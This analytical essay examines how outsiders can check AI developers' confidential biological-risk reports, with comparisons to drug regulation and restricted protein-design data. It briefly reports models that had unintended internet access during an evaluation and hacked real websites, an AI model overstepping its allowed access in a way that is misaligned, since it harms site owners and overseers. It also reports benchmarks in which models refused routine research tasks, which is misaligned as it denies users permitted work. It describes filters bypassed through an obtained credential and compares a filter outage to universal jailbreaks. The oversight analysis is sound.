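Anthropic had tried this kind of review the year before, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might undermine the people it worked for and asked METR, a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, to review the assessment (Anthropic, 2025). The company described this as a pilot for a "potential future accountability process".

METR then reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, using an unredacted copy and other non-public material from Anthropic. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) summarises Anthropic's argument and its redactions. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, and suggested more analysis in some places. The review covers two versions of the report because Anthropic revised it within weeks.

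In May, METR was much more critical of a different part of the Risk Report, where Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) again drew on non-public material. The reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, though this leaves open whether the rating was correct.

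METR's criticism is good evidence for confidential review. METR, an outside reviewer, saw private material and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so the public learned something it could not have worked out from the published text. But unlike an FDA refusal, the criticism had no direct consequences. METR published it about three months after the report, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and had no power to make Anthropic change the rating or restrict the model.

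The automation argument also resembles the one about novel weapons, since both depend on a judgement that Opus 4.6 is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. METR's objection gives outsiders a reason to want the same scrutiny of the biological sections, though the objection itself may not apply there because the evidence is different.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, published an outside review of the report in July 2026, Andrew Liu's *Review of Anthropic's Unredacted Chemical and Biological Risk Report*. SecureBio describes it as the first external review of its kind, according to *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a digest of biosecurity articles from Homeland Security Newswire. The digest gives the review's scope, the chemical and biological section of the February report, but not its findings.

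SecureBio was well qualified to review the report, but it had also contributed to the work under review. Anthropic names it as one of the organisations it consulted about how an attack might happen. SecureBio also wrote the virology questions with images and the creative biology questions in Anthropic's tables, and helped to develop the long virology tasks. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few organisations have the expertise to judge this work. However, a reviewer that helped to choose the tests may be slow to notice if they were the wrong ones, so a second reviewer with no part in designing them would be a useful check.

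SecureBio publishes the rules it follows when it assesses models, which build on a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. They deal with most of the ways in which a developer could influence a reviewer:

- **Access.** SecureBio asks for models without their safety filters, discloses which versions it tested, and states publicly when it thinks its access was too limited to judge something.
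- **Money.** It sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes nothing. It discloses which, and it never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- **Control.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal.
- **Redaction.** It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. Developers have no authority to remove its results in order to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.
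- **Effect of redaction.** When it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

The last rule gives outsiders the most help for the least risk. A reviewer can say whether the missing passages change its conclusion. This helps readers judge whether to worry about a gap, and it gives an attacker nothing. The reviewer could also publish how many redactions it accepted and rejected, as the European Medicines Agency did, without revealing the hidden text.

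Anthropic's next risk report, in August, contained a redaction that deserved such a warning. The company had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review criticised Anthropic for cutting an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The incident concerned the alignment of its models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, not biology. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. Even so, the company accepted that it might have removed more than it needed to, and no outsider could have established that from the published text.

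SecureBio's rules have limits too. They cover SecureBio's own results, so they stop a developer from censoring the reviewer but not from omitting unfavorable findings from its own report. SecureBio also wrote them for assessments in which it tests a model itself, not for reviewing a company's account of its tests and safeguards. The rules include nothing like an inspector's right to enter a site and examine its records. SecureBio decides what counts as hazardous partly by consulting academics, civil society and governments, and people who release protein-design data also have to decide what is hazardous.

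### The traffic that the filters missed

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that was not mentioned in any of the text published in February. According to The Next Web, the company introduced its biological filters in May 2025, but they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate the answers so that Anthropic can improve the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges over the 11 months.

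The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have brought a dangerous conversation to someone's attention. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 attacker. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threshold at which a model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 is the label for novel ones. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a CB-1 attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

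To check whether anyone had abused the gap, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and another 30 chosen at random from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

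This is a serious investigation, but it cannot prove that nothing happened. The average contractor produced about 2,660 exchanges, so short conversations do not necessarily mean that a person used the model only a little. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations the screening model missed. One way to estimate that is to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag, and The Next Web mentions no such sample. Even a clean sample would leave room for doubt. If staff read $n$ conversations and find nothing harmful, the highest share $p$ of harmful conversations that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

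$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Reading 3,000 conversations and finding nothing would therefore rule out a harmful share above about 1 in 1,000. Among a hypothetical 10 million conversations, up to 10,000 could still be harmful. Sampling can show that misuse was rare, but a single capable attacker could cause a catastrophe.

The Next Web does not report who first noticed the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, Anthropic received an outside tip about a separate, smaller problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which ran for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The timing does not establish a connection between the tip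 and the larger gap.

The public could not have found the gap by reading the February report. Anthropic listed the people who could use its models without the filters: up to 10,000 employees of the life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and "a few hundred" others. The list looked complete, but it left out the contractors, who outnumbered all the exempt users outside government by about five to one.

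The unredacted text would almost certainly not have helped either. In August, Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If Anthropic had not thought about these platforms, there was nothing about them to redact. Confidential reviewers can judge whether a company was right to withhold something, but the document gives them little help in finding problems the company overlooked. SecureBio's review appeared in July, after the gap had ended and before the public knew about it, and Homeland Security Newswire's notice does not indicate whether Liu had heard about the gap.

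The report contained a few clues that could have prompted a suspicious reader to ask the right question, though they would not have revealed the gap themselves. Anthropic wrote that it ran regular tests to confirm that the filters worked the same way on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service. A reviewer could have asked whether its models ran anywhere else. In an appendix on monitoring, Anthropic wrote that its automatic checks for misuse, including bioweapons development, covered much but not all of its internal traffic.

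The best way to find the gap would have been to compare the total volume of traffic to the models with the volume that had passed through the filters. The missing logs would not have hidden a difference this large, because the company still had the raw conversations. But a reviewer would have needed access to Anthropic's systems, or Anthropic staff willing to run the comparison and report the result honestly. FDA inspectors do something similar when they visit a trial site and compare the company's submission with patients' original records. Reading the application alone would not reveal a patient whom the company had left out.

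In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic had written that a period when the filters were down and harmful questions received answers would be somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, though worse. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question. Anthropic expected widely known, highly effective jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. For the contractors, the filters were off every day for 11 months. The comparison is imperfect because anyone could use a public jailbreak, while only people hired by a vendor could use this gap. Still, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

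Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction. It learned of the error, investigated it, changed its published rating and explained why, which companies in most industries rarely do unless a regulator prompts them. It also warned that, given this error, other similar problems were more likely to exist. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report moderately improved his opinion of the company, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst. He also describes another problem that Anthropic was slow to spot. Its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. By his account, Anthropic learned of this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

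Outsiders therefore learned about the filter gap because the developer chose to tell them. They had a wrong rating for about six months, and the gap was still open for the first two. There were no known victims to prompt anyone to look sooner.

### A new threshold and an unreviewed model

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In February, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, develop and use such weapons. Anthropic concluded that its models could not. By August, the threshold was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, they might have met it.

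The new wording has some advantages over "significantly help," which is vague enough that a model that only speeds up a literature search might qualify. An expert can more easily judge whether a model could replace a particular specialist on a team. thezvi accepts replacement as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could contribute. He also thinks a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when one of its own models is about to break it.

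Drug regulators limit this problem by agreeing on endpoints before a trial begins. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and can revise them between reports. A confidential reviewer could correctly confirm that a model falls below the current threshold even though the model already poses the danger described in the previous one. To guard against this, reviewers could report whether a model crosses the old threshold as well as the new one, without publishing anything hazardous.

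Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. Outside critics who examined the public evidence in September 2026 thought this was probably correct, but were mainly concerned about how much the judgement depended on a few people. Anthropic relied heavily on experts who questioned the model and assessed its scientific judgement. The critics believed there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

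The critics also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on a computational biology problem, while the model could use software tools for only two hours and generate up to a fixed amount of text. The critics estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted Anthropic to give the model a larger budget, show how its score changed as the budget grew, or justify the limit. They conceded that they could not be certain without more information. A reviewer who could see the settings and rerun the test with a larger budget could settle the matter quickly.

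Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study other risks, including what the model might do on its own, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. An unannounced one may have taken place, but the public cannot rely on a review it doesn't know about. The critics asked, at a minimum, for an assessor who could see all the non-public data behind the decision, put follow-up questions to the company and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review of the February report as the example to follow.

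Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help choose its directors, and the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi and The Next Web. The trust's power comes from Anthropic's own rules, unlike a regulator's power to demand the full record. SecureBio reviewed the evidence on Opus 4.6, and two months later Anthropic asked the public to accept its own judgement of a more capable model without disclosing a comparable review.

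## Protein-design data released only to approved readers

Anthropic decided for itself what to remove from its risk report. A 2025 paper in the journal Science also withheld dangerous details, but it had to satisfy the journal first, and it led to a permanent arrangement for sharing those details with approved readers.

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the 11 colleagues named on the *Paraphrase Project* page found a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous material. They reported it in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which came out after the manufacturers had patched the software.

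On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two, and that he and his co-authors then spent one and a half to two years working out how to release their results. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some thought nobody should ever share this kind of information because the consequences could be so severe, while others thought nobody could build defences without it.

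The authors left a lot out of their first submission. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that Science rejected the submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who co-led the project, recalls that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. The authors needed a way to make the study reproducible without giving those details to everyone.

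### How a researcher gets the data

They gave the hazardous material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology. The public can read the paper, but anyone who wants the rest must apply to IBBIS. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and one of the paper's authors, described three tiers of withheld material. The least sensitive contains the protein sequences the team designed with AI. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, and the most sensitive is the team's code. Horvitz's written account, Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, divides the material slightly differently and starts with low-risk summaries.

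Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Alexanian says that the authors borrowed from the checks DNA manufacturers already run on their customers, and that they tried to define what would disqualify someone instead of what would earn access. An applicant without a recognisable institution can explain why. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants are given the reasons and can reply if they think IBBIS is wrong.

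Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, copying a Stanford study of AI whose funding should last as long as the university. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. An endowment is better than yearly grants here because the committee need not worry that an unpopular decision will cost it next year's money.

IBBIS is still not fully independent of the people whose data it guards. The team that wanted to withhold the data provided the money, and an IBBIS employee helped write the paper. Such ties are not unusual (the FDA collects fees from drug companies), but IBBIS could ask someone with no connection to the study to check its decisions.

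The arrangement also allows for declassification "when risks subside", but Horvitz gives no date and no test for whether they have. Some of the material should become less dangerous as more manufacturers install the patch, since a record of what old software missed is of little use against new software. IBBIS could therefore tie the release of at least that part to how many manufacturers have updated.

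It is hard to tell how well the scheme works. Alexanian called it a pilot when the paper appeared, and hoped that people who tried to get access and failed would tell IBBIS why. A year later, there does not seem to be a public count of applications, approvals or refusals. The best sign of continued use is a 2026 follow-up by the same group, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which also withholds its supplementary data as an information hazard and directs readers to IBBIS. This shows that the group is willing to deposit more data there, but not that an independent researcher has obtained any or used it to check the original result. IBBIS could publish the number of requests, its reasons for refusal and its typical response time without helping an attacker.

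### Where the arrangement departs from drug-data release

A leak of the IBBIS data, like a leaked AI-bio finding, would mainly hurt an attacker's victims. Microsoft and IBBIS would lose little by comparison, so neither has a drug company's direct financial reason to guard the data. A leak would also be permanent, because high-risk data "can't be recalled" once it is on the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

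This gives IBBIS a reason to limit the number of readers, which a drug regulator publishing a trial report does not have. But readers also find mistakes. Suppose that each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a serious error in the study and a 0.5% chance of leaking the data, and that readers act independently. With $n$ readers,

$$P(\text{someone finds the error}) = 1 - 0.9^n \qquad P(\text{someone leaks}) = 1 - 0.995^n$$

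In an invented example, a single reader has a 10% chance of finding an error. Twenty readers have an 88% chance, with about a 10% risk of a leak. Two hundred are almost certain to find it, but the risk of a leak rises to 63%. Real readers who trained in the same field will tend to miss the same things, but the example suggests that a few dozen readers could do most of the checking that full publication would allow, and far more than a single confidential reviewer could.

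Anyone can read a trial report once a drug regulator releases it, but IBBIS has to ask applicants who they are and why they want the data, because the same data could help a defender or an attacker. The Cochrane researchers could refuse Roche's confidentiality agreement and eventually get the Tamiflu reports anyway, but an independent critic of the protein study has to sign one to see the withheld data. Horvitz does not explain whether a reader who has signed may say publicly that the data look harmless or that the study has a flaw.

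The protein-design researchers sorted their material by something like the European rule for drug data, which makes release the default. They asked whether publishing each item would increase the risk beyond what someone could already do with public tools, and Alexanian says this let them publish more. She also wants most applicants to succeed. But the researchers applied the test themselves, with advice from people they had chosen, whereas a European drug company has to convince an official that data should be withheld. Material that failed the researchers' test stays secret by default until IBBIS decides otherwise.

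### Disputing a danger that outsiders cannot see

An outsider can often challenge a claim of commercial secrecy without seeing the secret, for example by showing that the information is already public or that the product is no longer on sale. It is much harder to challenge a claim that a withheld passage is hazardous, because that depends on what is in it. People who have read it may have signed an agreement not to discuss it, and people who have not read it can only guess. An organisation could therefore hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous, with little risk of being challenged.

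Protein designers worried about this before the Science paper appeared. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, wrote that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods and advances". David Baker has no reason to dismiss the danger, since he helped organise the 2023 workshop for which Horvitz's team first prepared its study. He and George Church, a geneticist, wanted manufacturers to screen and record DNA orders, and saw no conflict between that and openness.

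IBBIS's promise to give reasons for a refusal deals with only part of the problem. A rejected applicant can dispute the committee's view of them, for example by proving that their laboratory exists, but the reply goes back to IBBIS, and neither Horvitz nor Alexanian mentions an appeal to anyone else. Neither describes a way for an outsider to dispute the classification by arguing that some of the data should never have been restricted or no longer need to be.

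The journal's reviewers were able to dispute what was withheld. They had not seen all of it, but they knew what a reader would need to reproduce the study, and Science could refuse to publish. Alexanian says that a lot of information "got added back in" between the December 2024 preprint and the final paper. Some of it may have become safer to publish as the patch spread. But the authors had probably withheld more than they needed to at first, as drug companies did when they first marked up their trial reports for European officials. AI developers rarely face such pressure, because they publish risk reports on their own websites and don't need an editor's consent.

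### Lists of what should stay private

Another reply to the objection is to agree publicly, in advance, on which categories of information count as hazardous. An outsider who cannot see a passage can then ask which category it belongs to, and a reviewer who has read it can answer without revealing its contents.

SecureBio's BioTIER could supply some of these categories, although SecureBio built it to test AI models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 15 experts with PhDs wrote 542 questions and approved them over three rounds of review. They put 249 in a set that a model should refuse to answer for anyone. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. These 398 questions make up the refusal set. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous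 subjects, and a model should always answer them.

A reviewer could use the same sets to classify a redaction by asking whether the missing passage would help answer a question in the refusal set. A passage that would help with one of the 149 dual-use questions might go to approved researchers, much as the IBBIS data do. This test would also protect much ordinary evidence from redaction. The number of people in an uplift trial, or the range of error around their scores, would not help anyone answer a dangerous biological question, so a developer could not easily justify hiding such numbers on safety grounds.

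The experts still had to decide which questions belonged in which set. In *BioTIER* (2026), which introduced the test, they call for a better definition of the threshold between benign and dangerous information. Among the 52 models they tested, the cautious ones that wrongly refused harmless questions mostly did so near that threshold, where people are also most likely to disagree about a redaction. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disagreements by reading the questions, because SecureBio gives the test only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

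BioTIER also has a narrower purpose than judging documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which one developer reports its model's results, cautions that the test measures refusal "under a specified policy for general users". A different policy could produce different sets. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, gave models 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Many of the 16 set-ups refused the routine tasks at least as often as the dangerous ones. SecureBio, by contrast, found that nearly all models answered nearly all of its harmless questions. LatchBio's customers benefit when models refuse less, but both results may be right, because LatchBio's tasks are longer and more disguised than SecureBio's questions. The results suggest that a hazard is easier to recognise in a direct question than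 in real research, which AI-bio findings more closely resemble.

In SecureBio's tests, the least cautious model refused under 10% of the questions in the refusal set, and every model whose weights anyone can download refused fewer than half. Withholding a passage from a report would have little point if a free model gave accurate and useful answers on the same subject, but SecureBio has so far scored only whether models refuse. It plans to assess the quality of their answers later. Developers' own filters are also an unreliable guide to what is hazardous. Over about three months, SecureBio found that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the refusal set rose by almost 30%, while two other developers' models became more permissive.

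The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers apply directly to AI-bio findings, so an outsider can use them more easily. The forum wants public reports to discuss statistical power and to state how well the human participants did, since stating this probably adds no risk. Power is difficult to discuss without the number of participants, which Anthropic left out for its planning trial. A critic can therefore point to the industry's own list and ask for the number without having to prove that it is harmless. For the disputed details of how testers enhanced a model, the forum suggested publishing the number of hours they had spent on it as a compromise.

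But the tiers leave the most important decisions to the developer. The forum recommends wider sharing only when there is "high confidence" that it will do no harm, and does not say who must be confident. The developer may also move 8 of the 18 listed items, including the headline findings and the names of the models tested, to a different tier depending on the results. Footnotes allow similar discretion over the exact field of biology and participant details.

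The forum is more specific than IBBIS about when secrecy should end. Developers may share a specific vulnerability in a model more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may last longer than a year if the vulnerability is still unfixed. The forum does not propose a similar time limit for its other tiers.

### Classifying data before anyone collects them

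In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose settling some questions of access before the data exist. They sort pathogen data that could be used to train biological AI models into five levels and suggest a form of access for each. They have some evidence that controlling such data would matter, since two biological models did worse on tests involving certain viruses when their developers left out data on those viruses.

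| Level | What it covers, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Certain traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
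| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural virus, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance |

For the upper levels, they recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where researchers run their own code on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. A critic could test a claim in such a system without holding a copy of the data, which IBBIS's agreements do not offer. The systems are expensive, and the authors want Congress to pay for one so that small laboratories can take part.

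Under the proposal, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify each project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying projects itself. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to a separate body.

The authors had learned from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, whose committees control access to people's genetic data. Scientists complained that those committees could take months, that some decisions seemed arbitrary and that appealing was difficult or impossible. IBBIS gives reasons for its refusals, but its founders have not mentioned a deadline or an independent appeal.

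A rule with an appeal body answers the objection better than a list alone. If the rule covers one kind of data on one family of viruses, anyone can argue in public that it is too broad, and the appeal body only has to decide whether a particular project falls under it. Neither the debate nor the decision requires the public to see the data. This approach would work less well for AI-bio findings, because a developer often cannot tell how dangerous a result is until it has run the test.

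The levels still depend on judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues consider existing US policy too vague because it asks scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace it with specific families, data types and quantities, and present the levels as hypotheses that researchers need to test. They also want the board to lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak so that scientists can share it quickly. Someone would have to decide when an outbreak was serious enough, at a time when the data might also be most useful to an attacker.

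The proposal would also open most of the protein study's data, which IBBIS guards, to everyone. Most of the proteins in the study were toxins, but the proposal's levels cover only viruses, and any data not listed there belongs in level 0. The reason is probably that the proposal aims to prevent pandemics, and toxins do not spread from person to person. Still, two groups of careful experts, both worried about AI and biology, would disagree about who should have access to the same files.

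The proposal has less support than some of the coverage implied. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers endorsed controls on biological data, at a conference on the risks of biotechnology. The framework would cover only new data, and Congress would have to create the board. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH start with its own rules. Existing NIH biosafety rules bind only institutions that accept its grants, so a private AI developer with no NIH funding could ignore similar rules on data.

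## Vioxx heart attacks and a laboratory trial of AI help

Rules about access determine who may read a finding, but someone still has to check whether it is correct. Researchers learned that the painkiller Vioxx was dangerous by counting heart attacks. AI developers and their critics have to rely on less direct evidence.

### How researchers found the heart risk

The drug company Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 under the brand name Vioxx. The drug was easier on the stomach and gut than older anti-inflammatory painkillers. The first warning of heart risks came from the VIGOR trial, in which about 4,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took a high dose of Vioxx and about as many took an older drug, naproxen. A later review, *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*, lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group.

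Merck had these results by 2000, but they were hard to interpret because nobody in the trial took a placebo. Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented them, or the gap might have been partly luck. Pooled results from other randomised trials showed no significant difference in risk, and studies of ordinary patients disagreed with one another, so the question stayed open.

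The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to test whether Vioxx could stop polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes 2,586 patients at 108 centres in 29 countries. Half took Vioxx for up to three years and half took a placebo. Doctors reported every serious event that might involve a blood clot. Outside specialists, who did not know which patients were taking the drug, decided which events met a definition written in advance. They confirmed 46 in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.

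Anyone can use the published counts to check that this was unlikely to be luck. Adding up the time that each patient spent in the trial gives 3,059 patient-years for Vioxx and 3,327 for the placebo. If the drug made no difference, about 48% of the 72 events should have fallen in the Vioxx group, which is 34.5 events, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{72 \times 0.48 \times 0.52} \approx 4.2$$

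The actual number was 46, about 2.7 standard deviations higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Neither a shorter trial nor a simple count of deaths would have revealed the danger, because the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and ten deaths each by the end. An independent safety board periodically reviewed the results. On its advice and that of the trial's steering committee, the trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck took Vioxx off the market.

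The review *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention* reports that the APPROVe result also led researchers to check the safety data from two similar trials of a related drug, celecoxib. In one of them, according to NEJM Clinician, 16 of 685 people on the lower dose had a serious heart problem or stroke, compared with 7 of 679 on a placebo. Researchers kept following the APPROVe patients and published a final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, in 2008.

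The safety board worked much like a confidential reviewer. Merck held the data, and a statistician showed the board how each group was doing, while patients and their doctors did not know which treatment each patient was getting. The error came out without outsiders reading the trial's records because the board kept receiving reports of new heart attacks and strokes. A reviewer who reads an AI developer's report gets no such updates.

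Even with Vioxx, the harm was hard to see without a comparison group. At the placebo group's rate, about 24 of the 46 patients would have had a clot, heart attack or stroke anyway, and no doctor could have said which 24. The drug was on sale for about five years before a trial settled the question. For a few medicines, such as those for smallpox, regulators have had no human outcomes to count. But enough patients and a fair comparison will eventually reveal most drug harms, as they did with Vioxx.

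### A trial in a real laboratory

The nearest AI counterpart to APPROVe is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which measured the success of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience at laboratory tasks. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

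An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

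The main outcome was whether a person completed all three of the core tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but almost everyone failed, and the group with AI did very slightly worse. In both this trial and the APPROVe drug trial, the results did not bear out a reasonable expectation.

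The secondary results look better for AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping living cells growing), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

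Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to make better use of the limited data. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in success and more than a doubling, but they estimated about an 85% chance of some benefit. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main result.

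The participants' impressions of AI were a poor guide to how much it helped them. During the trial, the people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model or other resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn partly by watching.

### What nine people can show

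The main result rests on the nine people who finished, four in the AI group and five in the other. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

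A larger trial could have narrowed the range. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%, using the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868)}{(0.132 - 0.066)^2} \approx 320$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which only looks for an improvement, and that would lower the number to about 250. They had about 76 per group. They had planned for 90% power, but on the assumption that nearly one in five people would succeed without AI. By their own later calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times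 in three.

A trial can also fail to detect a difference because its tasks are too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's 2024 pilot, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. There was no sign of uplift, but everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to help. In the larger trial, most people failed the hardest tasks with or without AI. The clearest difference appeared in cell culture, which was of intermediate difficulty.

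Outsiders can make these calculations because Hong and colleagues published the number of people in each group and the number who succeeded. They had also registered their plan and statistical methods, and they released their code, so readers can see what they changed. The researchers lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial ended, and they replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI. Outsiders have much less information about Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4.

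The laboratory trial also shows that publishing such detail need not be dangerous. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the board, but the funders had no authority over the design. However, the result was mildly reassuring, and it is hard to know whether a large, alarming effect would have been published in the same detail.

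### Novices in 2025 and attackers today

The trial's tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one process. The trial was harder in other ways. Participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help, whereas a determined attacker might work for years with several colleagues. The trial also left out problems that real attackers would face, such as obtaining materials without anyone noticing, so it offers no evidence on whether AI would help with those.

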